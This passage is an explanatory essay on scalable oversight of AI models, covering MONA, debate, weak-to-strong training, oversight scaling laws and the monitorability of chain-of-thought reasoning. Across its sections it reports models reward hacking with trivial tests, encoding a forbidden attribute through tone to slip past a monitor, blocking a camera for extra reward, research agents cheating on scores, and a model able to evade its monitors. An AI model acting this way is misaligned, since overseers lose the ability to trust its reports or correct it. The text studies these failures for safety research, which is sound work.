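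Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried almost exactly this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They told the model to program badly at the start so that it had room to improve. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs were better.

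In another environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning avoided the penalty by conveying nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned of an "extremely low margin". The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its performance.

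The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still used tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The last environment was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in a second block for more reward, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but it still succeeded without blocking the camera for a range of planning lengths.

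The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the copy's success as the approval. The model soon learned to pass nationality to the copy through its tone, and the cheating returned. The researchers recommend that overseers predict how useful an action will be without seeing its results. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might spot the hidden code and predict a high reward without mentioning the cheat.

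MONA preserves a weaker form of Christiano's point that an imitator won't deliberately do what its demonstrator wouldn't. The model can take steps its overseer would never have thought of, but it gets no reward for a plan whose merit the overseer can't see. The method should also help with corrigibility, because a model that is switched off loses only future rewards, which MONA gives no weight. But it would not remove a wish to survive that the model had learned from human text. Farquhar and colleagues similarly warn that a model's character could lead it to cheat even when reinforcement learning doesn't encourage it.

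MONA does not stop a model from winning approval with a single bad step, such as flattery. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough to judge, but a very capable model might do serious harm in a step that looks small.

### Giving the judge more help

Several methods are meant to make judges better. In **debate**, two models argue for opposite answers, a person or weaker model decides who is right, and the winner gets a reward. Proponents hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. A debater gets no direct reward for obedience, and might win with an argument so complicated that the judge misses its flaw. But if honest arguments usually win, the judge's approval can be accurate even for work that nobody could have assessed alone.

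In **weak-to-strong training**, a stronger model learns from examples labeled by a weaker supervisor. The aim is for the model to learn what the supervisor was trying to teach without copying its mistakes. Researchers measure how much of the gap the model closes between the supervisor's performance and the performance it would reach if trained on correct labels. For example, the supervisor might be right 60% of the time, and the model might be right 90% of the time if trained on correct labels. If the model is right 80% of the time after training on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered two thirds of the gap.

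This approach still trains the model on human judgement, but a strong model could learn to predict what its supervisor would say rather than to answer correctly. The two differ only where the supervisor is wrong, and in those cases the labels train the model to repeat the supervisor's mistakes.

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which describes using its models to work on this problem. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 found methods that recovered 97% of the gap in five days, compared with 23% for human researchers in seven days. These figures come from a news report. The test also had known answers, so a method that did well on it could still fail where nobody can supply the correct labels.

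Experts can also help without knowing the right answer. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease but have no idea what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgements. For questions with K possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field, the estimate is

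accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

where q is how often the model avoids an answer that a randomly chosen specialist has ruled out. If K is 4 and q is 90%, the model's accuracy is about 70%. At that accuracy, equally precise estimates need nearly four times as many of these judgements as ordinary correct answers. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to improve a system of AI agents. The method suits multiple-choice questions, but offers little help with a discovery that belongs to no existing field.

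People may also fail to say what they want. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, had a model break website planning into small choices for a non-expert, who could also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The resulting plans met up to 54% more of the user's requirements than plans made through ordinary conversation. The 54% gain was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worse with ordinary conversation than with none. Compared with no conversation, the gain was 19% for Gemini, 39% for GPT-5 and under 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the users were simulated.

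Zhou and colleagues also used the users' feedback as a reward to teach the model to ask better questions. Fewer misunderstandings should make the model more obedient. The method does less for corrigibility, because most of the questions come before the work starts.

### Overseeing a more capable model

How well these methods work depends on how much more capable the model is than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games in which one language model tried to evade oversight and another tried to stop it. They rated both on the Elo scale used in chess, where the chance that the overseer wins is

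p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

and d is the other player's rating minus the overseer's. They also needed a measure of general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. At a gap of 400 points on that scale, people would prefer the weaker model's answer about one time in eleven.

From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed at this gap:

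| Game | Overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by guessing. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better on most of the question sets, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer. Stronger attackers produced a working backdoor more often, but these were no harder to spot.

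These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate overseers. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer, and each 100 points of general ability add 100 points to a player's rating in the game. If the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, the first overseer has a 9% chance of successfully overseeing the final model directly. With four links of 200 points, each link succeeds 76% of the time and all four succeed 33% of the time. If the rules give neither side an advantage, direct oversight succeeds 1% of the time and all four links succeed only 0.3% of the time. Nesting helps most when the game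 already favours the overseer, and can reduce the chance of success when it doesn't.

The calculation treats the links as independent, but an overseer that missed a fault in its successor may have trained that successor to miss the same fault. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real links could depend on one another. They also told models to play the attacker, and overseeing such a model may differ from overseeing one that has its own reasons to deceive. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for real systems, but they give little reason to hope that oversight will keep up by itself.

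### Models as alignment researchers

Developers can also use models to find better training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten faults, including deception, flattery, invented facts and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small open model, ran each method for about half an hour and shared the results.

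An agent's score was the share of the safety gap its method closed. If a model behaves well in 40% of test cases before training and 85% afterwards, the method has closed 75% of the gap. Each method had to improve the model's results on several tests at once without noticeably damaging the model's general abilities.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten faults, the best method also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven.

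The comparison favours the agents because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but these figures compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was only 20%.

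The test most relevant to superintelligence used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, designed training data for it. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap. The version Anthropic released closed 72%.

This resembles iterated amplification, because many runs of a weaker model work at length on a problem and training puts the result into a stronger one. But methods won on their test scores rather than on a human leader's judgement. People chose the ten faults and the tests, and wrote the rules the agents had to follow. Other copies of Claude did the routine checking, reading the agents' code before each run and looking for cheating afterwards.

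The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents tried to disguise training data that imitated the tests. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Anthropic relied on Claude's written reasoning to catch them and warns that this might not work with future models. A monitor built on the same model as the agents may also share their blind spots. Separately, Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which is a concern for any scheme built from many copies of a model.

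Chen and colleagues say their results support a division of labour in which people choose the tests, models search for methods and people refine them. People would still judge what counts as misconduct, but none of the ten faults was resistance to correction or shutdown. They narrowed the paper's title from the original, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as developers would need them to if rewards erode obedience.

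### Keeping the reasoning readable

Process-based supervision needs steps that a person can read. If a model does the important work internally and then writes a plausible explanation, the overseer rewards the explanation rather than the work. Researchers therefore try to measure **monitorability**, which OpenAI defines as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is deceiving someone.

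In OpenAI's earlier results, models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to reduce monitorability much overall. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the written reasoning became shorter during training and monitorability fell. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a weakness that OpenAI found reassuring, because a model that can't choose what its reasoning looks like will find it hard to hide a plan there.

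GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, weakened both reassurances. Its model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% for controlling its own reasoning, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

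OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, and OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages inside innocent-looking text. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and so more obedient by that measure, but it had become harder to find out why it obeyed.

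Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times so it can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that this did not necessarily make Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Process-based supervision could then reward only actions and stated plans.

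Training can also make readable reasoning misleading. If a grader (here a language model that scores another model's work) penalizes reasoning that mentions cheating, the model being trained may learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI therefore aims to hide the reasoning from its automated graders, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally shown the reasoning to some of them while training recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which found no evidence that this had made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring them.

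Developers can reward a model's steps while hiding its reasoning from the overseer. To do this, they reward only the actions and plans that the model submits, and let a separate monitor read its private reasoning without affecting the reward. The overseer then has less information when rating a step. Asking the model to justify each action would provide more information, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it also makes it easier for the model to win approval for a bad action.

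### What human judgement costs

The main objection to all these methods is that a model rewarded only for what people can judge will miss the best ideas. Farquhar and colleagues accept this. Experts at first took AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol for a mistake, and later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible to produce such a move with MONA, though they expect MONA to go further than imitation and possibly to reach strongly superhuman ability.

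How much ability is lost depends partly on the help a judge gets. Experts understood move 37 once they had seen the rest of the game. A judge relying on first impressions would have rejected it, but one who could question two debaters about the position might have approved it before it was played. But each kind of help also gives the model, or its helpers, another way to influence the verdict.

The loss also depends on how accurate the alternative reward is. In Go, winning is exactly what the developers want, so human approval can only hinder training. Formal proofs are similar. In the programming experiment, the outcome reward was inaccurate, and the model trained with MONA scored lower on that reward while writing better programs. On work without a reliable checker, some of the ability that human judgement appears to sacrifice is just a higher score on an inaccurate reward.

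Other measured drawbacks are extra computation and labour. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computation to run, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". A developer could more easily supply several times as much computation or expert time than accept a limit that no amount of spending removes.

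Nobody appears to have measured how much human judgement limits a leading model. MONA's language-model experiments had only two steps each, and Chen and colleagues' agents searched for high test scores rather than human approval. Researchers could train two copies of a model on formal mathematics, rewarding one for proofs that pass the checker and the other for steps that mathematicians rate as promising. Testing both with the checker would show how much performance is lost by training on human judgement, in the field where that loss is probably largest.

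Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's models, because those models can still do only limited harm and developers can usually detect and correct reward hacking. They want researchers to study the trade-off before models become strongly superhuman. Developers who wait until they can no longer detect cheating will also find it hard to tell when they need to switch to MONA.
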